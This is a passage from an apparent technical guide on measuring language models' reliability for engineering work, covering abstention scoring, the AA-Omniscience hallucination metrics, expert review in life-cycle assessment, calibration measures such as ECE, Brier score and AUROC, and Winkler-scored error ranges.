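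The rule works only if the model can estimate how likely it is to be right. If a model answers whenever it seems 90% certain but is right only 70% of the time, it loses an average of 2 points per answer at the 90% target and would score higher by not answering. A tester can check for this by asking the same questions with targets of 50%, 75% and 90%. The model should answer fewer questions as the target rises, and more than 90% of its answers at the 90% target should be right. This test doesn't require the model to report its confidence as a number, a skill that is tested separately.

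Three grades are also a coarse way to score engineering answers. A density that is 3% off gets the same penalty as one that is off by a factor of ten, and a wrong answer gets the same penalty whether it is stated flatly or hedged. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge both limits and note that access to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search fails.

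The weakest part of the argument is the claim that grading keeps models guessing. Kalai and colleagues support it with logic and their survey of tests, but they don't train two versions of a model under different scoring rules and compare them. Later results show that developers can greatly reduce guessing while most tests still use right-or-wrong grading. Artificial Analysis found that the hallucination rate at maximum effort fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four percentage points. Those figures imply that wrong answers fell by more than 40%.

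On the other hand, some influential rankings now penalise guesses, as Kalai and colleagues recommended. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm's overall ranking weights accuracy on AA-Omniscience at 10% and avoiding hallucinations on it at 5%. For a model with 60% accuracy and a 25% hallucination rate, a guess then raises the expected score only if it has more than about a 65% chance of being right. Developers who care about the ranking therefore have a reason to reduce guessing, so Astra's improvement is compatible with the argument but doesn't prove it.

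### What the AA-Omniscience scores measure

Let c be the number of correct answers, d the partly correct ones, i the incorrect ones and a the abstentions. Jackson and colleagues report

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+d+i+a}$$

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{d+i+a}$$

$$\text{index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+d+i+a}$$

The index runs from −100 to 100. It subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so it has the same break-even point as a 50% confidence target.

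In November 2025, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. The hallucination rate applies to the 61% of questions it did not answer correctly, so about 49% of all its replies were wrong and its index was about −10 (39 − 49). Claude 4.1 Opus had the best index of the 36 models, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%, so about 31% of its replies were wrong. The table gives the same breakdown for four models, calculated from the published figures, and for an imaginary model that refuses every question.

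| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or abstained | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | About 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | About −6 |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | About −10 |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |

A user who read GPT-5's 81% as the share of false answers would overestimate that share by more than 30 percentage points. Because the rate leaves out correct answers, it can also rise when a model improves. A model with 60 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 30 abstentions has a rate of 25%. If an improved version correctly answers 20 of the 30 questions the model had abstained on, and nothing else changes, the rate doubles to 50% with the same 10 wrong answers.

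For the same reason, a model that knows very little can have the lowest rate. On the September 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate at 1%. A model could get this rate by answering 3 questions in 100 correctly, getting 1 wrong and abstaining on 96. It would rarely mislead anyone, but an engineer would learn almost nothing from it. Such a model might still be useful in a larger system that sends every question the model can't answer to a search tool.

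The index has a similar weakness. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that refused every question would have placed fourth out of 36 in November 2025, though even the most cautious model they tested attempted 42% of the questions. They suggest that a future version could halve the penalty for wrong answers. This would encourage models to guess with as little as a one-in-three chance of being right. That chance is far too low for an engineer who won't check the answers, though the change would suit a user who checks every value anyway.

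A better solution is to publish the shares of right and wrong answers, so that users can apply their own penalty for wrong ones. With a penalty of 1, Claude 4.1 Opus scores higher than Claude 4.5 Haiku. With any penalty above about 2.1 (a confidence target of 68%), Haiku scores higher, although it gets fewer than half as many questions right. This calculation assumes that neither model would change its answers if it knew the penalty, which is probably unfair to both. That is why Kalai and colleagues want the target stated in the question. Jackson and colleagues tell models that abstaining is better than a wrong answer, but not how much better.

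### Scores in late 2026

Scores on the original questions rose quickly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported an index of 13 for Gemini 3 Pro and 4.8 for Claude 4.1 Opus. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44. A change in grading in August produced part of the gain, but Artificial Analysis (2026) describes its effect on scores as slight.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It leaves out the questions that had become too easy and the 600 that the firm had published. Most models score lower on it, so its results are not comparable with those of the first version. The index is now called the net score. At the beginning of November, Artificial Analysis listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. With 3,000 questions, these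 scores have a margin of error of two to three points, so the order of second and third place may be due to chance.

Fable 5.1's accuracy of 68% and net score of 46 mean that about 22% of all its replies were wrong, so its hallucination rate must be about 69%. Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%, and its net score then implies that about 59% of its replies were right and fewer than 5% were wrong. Carbon gives somewhat fewer right answers than Fable 5.1, but it gives wrong answers less than a quarter as often. At a 90% confidence target, with a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer, Carbon would score roughly 18 and Fable 5.1 about −130. Fable 5.1 would score higher only for a user willing to accept answers with about a one-in-three chance of being right.

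Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate is 4%, so it answered at most 4% of all the questions wrongly, whatever its accuracy. Unlike MiniCPM5-1B, whose rate is 1%, Gemini 4 Argon is a large, capable model, so its result is good evidence that a model can learn to abstain without becoming useless.

These figures don't predict how often a model will get a common engineering value wrong, such as the density of steel, because Artificial Analysis chose questions that leading models struggled with, and most have nothing to do with engineering. Rankings also differ by subject. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led overall, but Grok 4 was the best in science, engineering and mathematics, and its smaller version, Grok 4 Fast, came seventh in that field and sixteenth overall. An engineering firm would learn more from a few hundred questions about the materials, standards and products it uses. The test would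 need many questions about rare values, because a model that knows all the common ones would otherwise have no reason to abstain.

### Expert review in life-cycle assessment

Some technical questions have no single reference answer, so experts have to judge the replies. Many of these questions arise in life-cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. For example, published estimates of emissions from bioenergy range from −56 to 163 grams of CO₂ equivalent per megajoule, depending on what the analyst includes. A recall question about such a quantity should name the source or method as well as the product.

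In *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA*, Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues (2025) asked 17 practitioners to judge replies from 11 models to 22 tasks. The practitioners completed 168 reviews without knowing which model had written each reply. The models had no search or other tools. The reviewers found incorrect or misleading information in 37.2% of the replies.

That figure includes replies with problems other than false facts. A long, otherwise good reply was counted if it had a single flaw, and in a trial run some reviewers marked accurate replies as misleading because of their explanation or format. Donaldson and colleagues separately estimated that around one in five answers had factual errors. Only a handful of replies had more than one reviewer, so it is impossible to tell how often two experts would have agreed.

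The differences between models are even less certain. The share of flawed replies ranged from 25% for three models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, to 62.5% for DeepSeek-R1. The survey displayed DeepSeek-R1's working and its final answer as one continuous text, which confused reviewers and probably worsened its result. The best results may be partly due to luck. If all 11 models had a true flaw rate of 37% and 16 reviews each, on average two or three of them would score 25% or lower by chance.

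Some tasks asked for references to support a statement, which is a good test of recall because a reviewer can check whether a cited document exists. Some models invented up to 40% of their citations. Reviewers found no invented citations from the Claude, Mistral, Nova and OpenAI models, and Donaldson and colleagues cautiously conclude that the true rate for these models is below about 10%. Their rule of thumb is that detecting a given rate takes at least one divided by that rate in citations, or 10 citations for a rate of 10%. Ten citations are too few to rule out a 10% rate, because a model that invents one citation in ten would still produce ten genuine ones in a row 35% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10%, a tester needs 29 citations, all genuine.

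All 11 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from early 2025 or before. Scores on AA-Omniscience have risen so much since then that 37.2% is probably too high for a current model and shouldn't be quoted as a current figure. There are only 22 tasks, so a consultancy could run them on the model it uses now, with two reviewers for each reply and an explicit option for the model to abstain.

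## Testing stated confidence against accuracy

Even a model that abstains sensibly gets some answers wrong. An engineer with 200 calculated values and time to check only 40 needs to know which 40 to check. A confidence figure for each value would help if the low figures went mostly to wrong values. To estimate how many of the other 160 are wrong, the engineer also needs the figures to be accurate probabilities, so that one in 20 of the values given at 95% confidence is wrong. A model can rank its answers well and still report confidence figures that are far too high, so a tester has to measure both the ranking and the accuracy of the probabilities.

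### Three ways to obtain a confidence figure

The simplest way to get a model's confidence in an answer is to ask for it. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) end each four-option question with a request for the probability that the answer is correct, as a whole number from 0 to 100, where 100 means complete certainty and 25 a random guess. Asking works with any model and needs only one call to it. But the model produces the figure as text, like the rest of its reply, so the wording of the request can change it. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with equivalent requests about the same fixed answers, in which the wording alone moved between 4.0% and 9.1% of the answers across a threshold of 80% confidence. A tester should therefore choose one wording and keep it when the model goes into use.

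A model also computes a probability for every token it writes. If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the whole answer has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.68. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so testers often use the geometric mean, which is 0.88 here. The model computes the token probabilities anyway, but the tester needs access to them, which open-weight models provide and many commercial services don't. According to an error message quoted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the company's reasoning models do not support the feature.

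Token probabilities measure how likely a piece of text is, not whether it is true. Once a model has worked through the clamped-end formula and arrived at 2.0 mm, it is almost certain to write "2.0" as its final answer, even though the beam is simply supported. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, had planned to test token probabilities against accuracy and ran into this problem. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, measured its size in five small open-weight models. On a hard set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B was right 35% of the time, and the probabilities of its answer tokens were off by an average of 62 percentage points. Averaging over all the tokens of the working reduced the gap to 46 points, which is still too large for the result to be used as a probability.

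Post-training makes token probabilities less reliable. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open-weight models before and after post-training, which made them more accurate but widened the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 13 points.

The remaining method is to ask the same question several times and take the share of replies that give the most common answer as the confidence. If 8 of 10 replies put the beam's sag at 10.0 mm, the confidence is 80%. For numerical answers, the tester needs a tolerance to decide which replies count as the same. The method works with closed models, but ten replies cost ten times as much as one, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes in its comparison of methods.

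Agreement between replies can't reveal a mistake that a model makes every time. A model that always picks the clamped-end formula will answer 2.0 mm ten times out of ten. In the experiments of *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, all three further replies repeated the mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine factual errors and two of Claude Sonnet's eight. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that when at least 80% of the older GPT-4.1's replies to a very hard science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Reasoning at length before answering doesn't solve the problem. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that it makes a model's errors more consistent.

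Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three reasoning models on 17 tasks. Combining stated confidence and agreement across two replies separated right answers from wrong ones better than using either signal alone with many more replies. The gain was largest in mathematics, so the combination is an option to try for engineering calculations, and it needs only two replies per question.

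### Scoring the figures

Suppose a model answers 100 problems and states its confidence each time.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 51 | 85% | 10 points |
| 70% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 0 points |
| All answers (average 85%) | 100 | 79 | 79% | 6 points |

A calibration plot shows these groups as points, with stated confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The 70% group is on the diagonal, while the 95% group is below it, so the model is overconfident there. When a model gives many different confidence figures, the tester first sorts the answers into bins, such as 80–90% and 90–100%.

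The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N the total. In the example, it is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy, here 85% − 79% = 6 points. It equals the calibration error only because neither group is underconfident. If the model had got 32 of the 40 answers given with 70% confidence right, its overconfidence would have fallen to 2 points, but the calibration error would have risen to 0.10. This is because errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the overconfidence figure. Errors can also cancel within a wide bin, so the choice of bins affects the calibration error.

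Chance also inflates the calibration error in a small test. A perfectly calibrated model that gave these 100 confidence figures would still show an error of about 0.04 on average, because the number of correct answers in each group varies by luck. But the gap at 95% is unlikely to be luck, because a calibrated model would get nine or more of those 60 answers wrong only about three times in a thousand.

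The Brier score avoids bins by comparing each figure with the outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

where p_i is the stated confidence and y_i is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. A right answer at 95% adds only 0.0025 to the sum, but a wrong one adds 0.9025. The total for the example is

$$51(0.0025) + 9(0.9025) + 28(0.09) + 12(0.49) = 16.65$$

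which gives a score of 0.1665.

If the model had instead reported 79% for every answer, all the answers would fall in one bin with an accuracy of 79%, so the calibration error would be zero. The Brier score would also improve slightly, to 0.1659. But the confidence figures would no longer show which answers were more likely to be wrong. With the original figures, an engineer who checked the 40 answers given at 70% confidence would find 12 of the 21 errors, while checking 40 answers at random would find about 8.

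The constant figure has a better Brier score because the original figures' penalty for being too high at 95% (0.0060) is larger than their credit for separating safer answers from riskier ones (0.0054). Lowering the 95% figure to 85% would remove the penalty and keep the credit, giving a score of 0.1605.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures only the separation. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. The example has 79 × 21 = 1,659 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 612 pairs and the two are tied in 795, so the AUROC is (612 + 397.5)/1,659 = 0.61. A constant confidence of 79% gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

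*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) considers AUROC less useful in practice than calibration, because AUROC ignores whether confidence figures mean anything as probabilities. But someone deciding which values to check needs the figures to be in the right order, which AUROC measures. A tester can correct figures that are too high, while figures that don't separate right answers from wrong ones are much harder to use. Reporting the Brier score, calibration error and AUROC together takes little effort, since all three need only a confidence figure and a grade for each answer.

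### Overconfidence on hard questions, underconfidence on easy ones

Michael and colleagues asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to state their confidence on six sets of questions. Their stated confidence averaged 88%, and they were right 79% of the time. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance test, where they averaged 58.6%, and on judging whether given answers were true or invented. On easier science and reading questions, nearly all were underconfident.

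Psychologists have long known this pattern in people as the hard-easy effect. The most likely explanation is that difficulty affects accuracy more than it affects confidence. For example, a model that always reported 80% confidence would show the full effect, because it would be overconfident where it was right less than 80% of the time and underconfident where it was right more often.

Logic puzzles and science questions differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues designed a test, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. The model learns a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. It then predicts the age at death and states the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The true probability comes from official US life tables. For a prediction k and a margin of r years, it is

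$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i$$

where S_i is the chance of living from the given age to age i, and q_i the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. The formula gives the true probability for every single answer, so the tester doesn't have to collect many answers and count the right ones.

With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The true probability therefore rose by 82 percentage points, but the models' confidence rose by only 46.

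These averages combine two types of model with very different results. The five reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a mean confidence of 53.5% against a true probability of 54.2%, with a calibration error of 0.037. The six chat models had a mean confidence of 66.5% against a true probability of 52.8%, with a calibration error of 0.150. Claude Haiku 3 hardly adjusted its confidence to the difficulty. Reasoning models seem to have mostly solved calibration on this task, but its difficulty may be unusually easy to judge, since a one-year margin is clearly harder to hit than a 20-year one. The difficulty of an engineering problem is often less obvious.

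Because of the hard-easy effect, a model that looks well calibrated, or even underconfident, on textbook beams may be badly overconfident on an unusual shell structure. So the test problems should be about as hard as the intended work, and the tester should report calibration separately for easy and hard problems.

### Ratings in water engineering, and a model's trust in its own answers

For *Evaluating Hydro-Science and Engineering Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Hu, Shan and colleagues (2025) wrote 4,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese on subjects such as river flow, dams and industry standards. They asked two models to rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp gave higher ratings when it was right, with an average of 4.64, than when it was wrong, with an average of 4.15. But both averages are close to the top of the scale, so a user would learn fairly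 little from a rating of 4 or 5.

The smaller GLM-4-32B rated its confidence 5 out of 5 on 81.4% of the questions and got 74.4% of those right. Answers it rated 4 were right only 34.8% of the time. Its overall accuracy was 68%, so roughly two thirds of its wrong answers carried the top rating. The lower ratings were still useful, because an engineer who checked every answer rated below 5 would review fewer than a fifth of the answers and find about a third of the errors. Hu and colleagues draw calibration curves for both models, but a rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't correspond to a fixed probability. A percentage scale would have shown the degree of overconfidence more clearly.

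Hu and colleagues showed each model its own answer before asking for the rating, and this may have raised the figures. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested this by showing models a question with an identically worded answer, presented once as the model's own earlier reply and once as part of the user's message. They measured confidence as a percentage, as a choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", and as the token probability of "true" when the model had to say whether the answer was correct.

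All three methods gave higher confidence for the model's own answers. On a widely used test of academic knowledge, the average difference across six open-weight models was 18 points when confidence was expressed as a percentage and 27 points when it was expressed as a phrase. For GPT-5.2, the differences were 11 and 22 points. This is surprising because other research has found that models tend to agree with their users, which should have had the opposite effect.

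The multiple-choice experiment probably exaggerates the harm to calibration. To see how confidence varied, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer, including options it would never have chosen. Three quarters of these answers were wrong by design, so any increase in confidence mostly made calibration worse. School mathematics problems with open numerical answers are closer to ordinary use. On these problems, the difference averaged 10 percentage points, but it ranged from 30 points for Llama 3.1 8B to less than 1 for the larger Qwen3 model.

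The proposed remedy is for the user to copy the answer into a new message, as if someone else had written it, and ask how likely it is to be correct. This lowers the model's stated confidence, which improves calibration wherever the model is overconfident. It could make calibration worse on easy problems, where a model may already be underconfident, so it is worth testing both ways of asking on the same problems.

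### Why a Brazilian exam study found confidence informative

Godoy (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Alvorada-Bench*. Twenty models answered 4,515 multiple-choice questions from Brazilian university entrance exams under three prompts, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. The answers with the highest confidence were right more than 90% of the time, and accuracy fell steadily as confidence fell. Godoy describes the models as well calibrated and suggests using their confidence to decide which answers people should review.

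These results disagree with the water engineering study less than they appear to, because confidence was informative in both. The 20 models averaged 81% on the exams and just over 90% at the highest confidence, a difference of about 10 points. GLM-4-32B scored 68% overall and 74% at its top rating. The Brazilian results look better partly because the models found the questions easier. Godoy doesn't report a calibration error, so how closely the ratings matched accuracy is unknown.

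Pooling the models may also have made confidence look more informative than it was. Suppose a strong model is right 95% of the time and always reports a confidence of 10, while a weak one is right 60% of the time and always reports 7. Neither model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. In the pooled data, however, answers rated 10 are right far more often than answers rated 7, so confidence looks very informative. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found almost exactly this pattern when six leading models had to work out which answer a teenager had written. For five of the six, stated confidence was uninformative or even misleading about whether the answer was right, but average confidence differed greatly and reliably between models.

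The mixture of subjects could have a similar effect. The models got about 94% of the humanities questions right but only 63% of the mathematics questions, so a model's confidence would appear to track its accuracy if it were simply lower for mathematics. That would not help an engineer who asks only for calculations. Many of the exam questions had also been public for years. A model that had memorised an answer would be right to be confident, but that is little evidence of how reliable its confidence would be on a new design. Separate calibration results for each model on the two engineering entrance exams in the set, where average accuracy was 61% and 68%, would be much more relevant to engineers.

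### Models released in 2026

Developers rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the technical reports of nine model families, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Most of the evidence therefore comes from outside researchers.

ConfidenceBench has 200 unpublished questions, divided equally among spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts a model cannot know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The table shows the four models from 2026 and a human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The last column, calculated from the published accuracies, gives the Brier score each would have received by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

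| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score because Gemini was right more often, while Opus's confidence figures were more informative. The volunteer answered fewer questions correctly than either model but was the best at judging which answers to trust. Flash-Lite would have scored much better if it had reported 55% confidence every time.

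ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare the models with a random guesser who always reports 25%, which gives a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of their 15 models did worse. That baseline is misleading, because a guesser who is nearly always wrong, and expects to be, gets a good Brier score. Against a constant figure equal to its own accuracy, only Flash-Lite did clearly worse. On the other hand, the unknowable questions make separation easy for any model that recognises them and reports 25%. Real engineering problems seldom divide so neatly into the knowable and the unknowable.

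The same two leading models look far worse on Humanity's Last Exam. Scale AI, which runs a leaderboard for the test, calculates calibration error by squaring the gaps between stated confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so large gaps count for more. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists February 2026 results of 45.9% accuracy and 50% calibration error for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and 34.4% and 46% for Opus 4.6. The different formula and the test's faulty reference answers account for some of the increase in calibration error, but the hard-easy effect would also predict an increase. Because calibration depends on the questions as well as the model, a figure from one test can't be assumed to hold on another.

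The timing of the question also matters. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before they attempted a problem and again after they answered it.

| Model and task | AUROC before | AUROC after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4, logic puzzles | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
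| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic puzzles | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.47 |

Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence before attempting the mathematics problems did not predict which ones it would get right. Its confidence afterwards separated right from wrong answers fairly well. On the logic puzzles, it was more overconfident after answering than before. Kale concludes that confidence before solving is too unreliable to use for deciding, for example, which problems to pass to a stronger model. For calculations, asking for confidence after the answer looks like the better default. Some of the calibration error may come from the grading, since the models could answer in any format and software then looked for a match with the reference answer.

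The most extreme overconfidence appeared on problems that nobody had solved. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it believed it had at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed problems that were unclear or already solved, which left 87. The model's average estimate of its chance of success was 61.7%, but it settled only 9 (10.3%). Its calibration error was 0.513, and its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received by reporting 50% for every problem.

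The model probably made this worse by choosing problems that it judged solvable, since that list was bound to include many whose difficulty it had underestimated. Its estimates were still useful for choosing where to start. It settled 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75%, but only 5 of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.71, with a margin of error of about ±0.2 because there were only nine successes. Khaitan and colleagues recommend using such figures to rank problems, not as probabilities. That is sensible advice for engineers too, at least until they have tested the figures on their own kind of problem.

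### Correcting the figures

A tester can often correct overconfident figures without changing the model. Isotonic regression, a standard method, replaces each confidence figure with the accuracy observed around that level while keeping the order of the answers. In the worked example, it would change 95% to 85% and leave 70% unchanged. Ma and colleagues applied it to token probabilities and found that about 50 graded answers were enough for a large improvement. For Llama 3.1 8B on the hard mathematics set, it cut the calibration error of the answer tokens from 0.62 to 0.06. The method requires only confidence figures and graded answers, so it can also correct stated confidence.

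The correction doesn't transfer reliably to other models or problem sets. When Ma and colleagues fitted it to Llama's answers on the hard set and applied it to an easier one, Llama's calibration error rose by 0.19. A correction fitted to a Qwen model raised Llama's calibration error on the easier set by 0.46. Testers should therefore fit the correction to the model and kind of problem they are testing, and refit it whenever the provider updates the model.

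Fifty answers are too few to test a model that is almost always right, because the sample may contain no errors. A tester needs about 300 answers given at 99% confidence, all of them correct, to confirm with 95% certainty that such answers are wrong less than 1% of the time.

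## Testing error ranges around numerical estimates

A confidence figure suits answers that are either right or wrong, but many engineering estimates are neither. If a model estimates that a new foundation will settle by 25 mm, the actual settlement will almost certainly differ, and the engineer needs to know by how much it might. It is therefore more useful to ask the model for a range, such as 15 to 40 mm, that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

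### What the range has to allow for

An estimate of concrete strength can be off even when nobody has made a mistake. Cylinders from the same mix differ in strength (physical variability), and the testing machine adds measurement error. Someone who has never tested the mix also doesn't know its average strength. More tests would give a better estimate of the average, but the cylinders would still differ. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) similarly separates uncertainty due to randomness in a physical process from uncertainty that better data or a better model would reduce.

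Suppose 100 concrete cylinders have an average compressive strength of 40 MPa, with a standard deviation of 4 MPa. A 90% range for the average strength of the mix is then 39.3 to 40.7 MPa, while a 90% range for the next cylinder is 33.4 to 46.6 MPa. A test question must state which range the model should give, or the model may give the narrower one when the wider one was intended and look overconfident.

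Textbook problems have no physical variability, because the beam formula gives 10.0 mm every time. The same is true of many computer simulations. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to imitate simulations of cars and airfoils, and attribute the remaining errors to the networks rather than to chance. Likewise, a range around a language model's answer to the beam problem reflects only possible mistakes in its method and arithmetic.

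### Coverage and the Winkler score

Coverage is the share of stated ranges that contain the true value. If a model gives 100 ranges at 90% confidence, about 90 should contain the true value, although chance alone could move the count for a perfectly calibrated model from about 84 to 96. Comparing coverage with the requested confidence level measures calibration for ranges, as the expected calibration error does for single probabilities.

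A model can achieve high coverage with ranges that are too wide to use. It could reach 100% by stating that every beam sags between 0 and 1 km. It could hit a 90% target exactly by giving that range for nine beams in ten and a range too narrow to contain the true value for the tenth. Lawal and colleagues found that Gaussian processes, a standard statistical technique, reached full coverage on unfamiliar cases by giving ranges twice as wide as the spread of values in the data.

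The Winkler score, which the statistician Robert Winkler proposed in 1972, also takes account of width:

$$S = (U - L) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,d$$

where L and U are the lower and upper ends of the range, d is the distance from the true value to the nearer end if it lies outside (and zero if it lies inside), and α is the allowed share of misses. At 90%, α is 0.1, so every millimetre outside the range costs 20 points. Lower scores are better. The table scores four possible ranges for the beam that sags 10.0 mm.

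| 90% range | Width | Distance outside | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 9 mm | 1 | 1 | 21 |
| 7 to 12 mm | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 9.5 to 10.5 mm | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 to 100 mm | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The factor of 20 makes honest ranges the best strategy. Raising the upper end by 1 mm always adds 1 point to the penalty, but it also removes 20 points if the true value lies beyond the new end. Raising it therefore improves the average score only if the chance of the true value lying beyond the new end is more than 5%. The same holds for lowering the lower end, so the best range leaves a 5% chance on each side. The Brier score similarly rewards honest reporting of single probabilities.

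A score in millimetres can't be averaged with one in kilonewtons, so Lawal and colleagues divide each score by the spread of values in its dataset. Another option is to apply the scoring formula to the logarithms of the values, which turns differences into ratios but works only for quantities that are always positive.

Coverage and the average score also don't show whether the misses fall above or below the range. If a glass partition under the beam tolerates 12 mm of deflection and the model's 90% range is 7 to 12 mm, the engineer might assume a 5% chance of damage. But a model with exactly 90% coverage could have all its misses above the range, which would make the chance 10%. Counting the misses at each end separately would reveal this.

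### FermiEval and the 99% ranges that held the truth 65% of the time

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, used estimation questions from a school science competition to build FermiEval, a test of models' error ranges. One question asks how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). The reference answers are powers of ten, and the model gives its range as two whole-number exponents. On 500 test questions, ranges given with 99% confidence contained the answer only about 65% of the time.

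Coverage barely rose with the confidence level requested. GPT-4o mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time when it was asked for 90% confidence, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. At the 99% level, each power of ten between the answer and the range adds a penalty of 200 points, so GPT-4o mini's average score of 238 implies that its misses averaged roughly three powers of ten, a factor of 1,000. A few extreme cases may account for much of that average. Some reference answers may also be wrong, but about a third of them would have to be wrong to explain the whole gap between 64% and 99%.

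Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model works out a reasonable distribution of possible answers but, in any one reply, uses only a slice of it as if it were the whole. They call this the perception tunnel. If the slice holds a share β of the distribution, a range requested at level 1 − α covers

$$\beta\,(1-\alpha)$$

of the whole, assuming the full distribution is right. With β = 0.65, the ranges would cover 59%, 62% and 64% at the three levels, close to GPT-4o mini's results.

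This is only a hypothesis. A simpler explanation that fits the flat coverage equally well is that the models give much the same range whatever confidence level the prompt specifies. Asking the same question many times could help decide between them, because the slice should move from reply to reply if the hypothesis is right. Epstein and colleagues prove that, in that case, the correct 90% range would run from the 5th percentile of the lower ends to the 95th percentile of the upper ends.

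Building ranges from GPT-4o mini's token probabilities, instead of asking the model for them, raised coverage at the 90% level from 63% to 85% but worsened the Winkler score from 27.9 to 33.3. A tester who measured only coverage would have judged this a clear improvement.

### Results for larger and newer models

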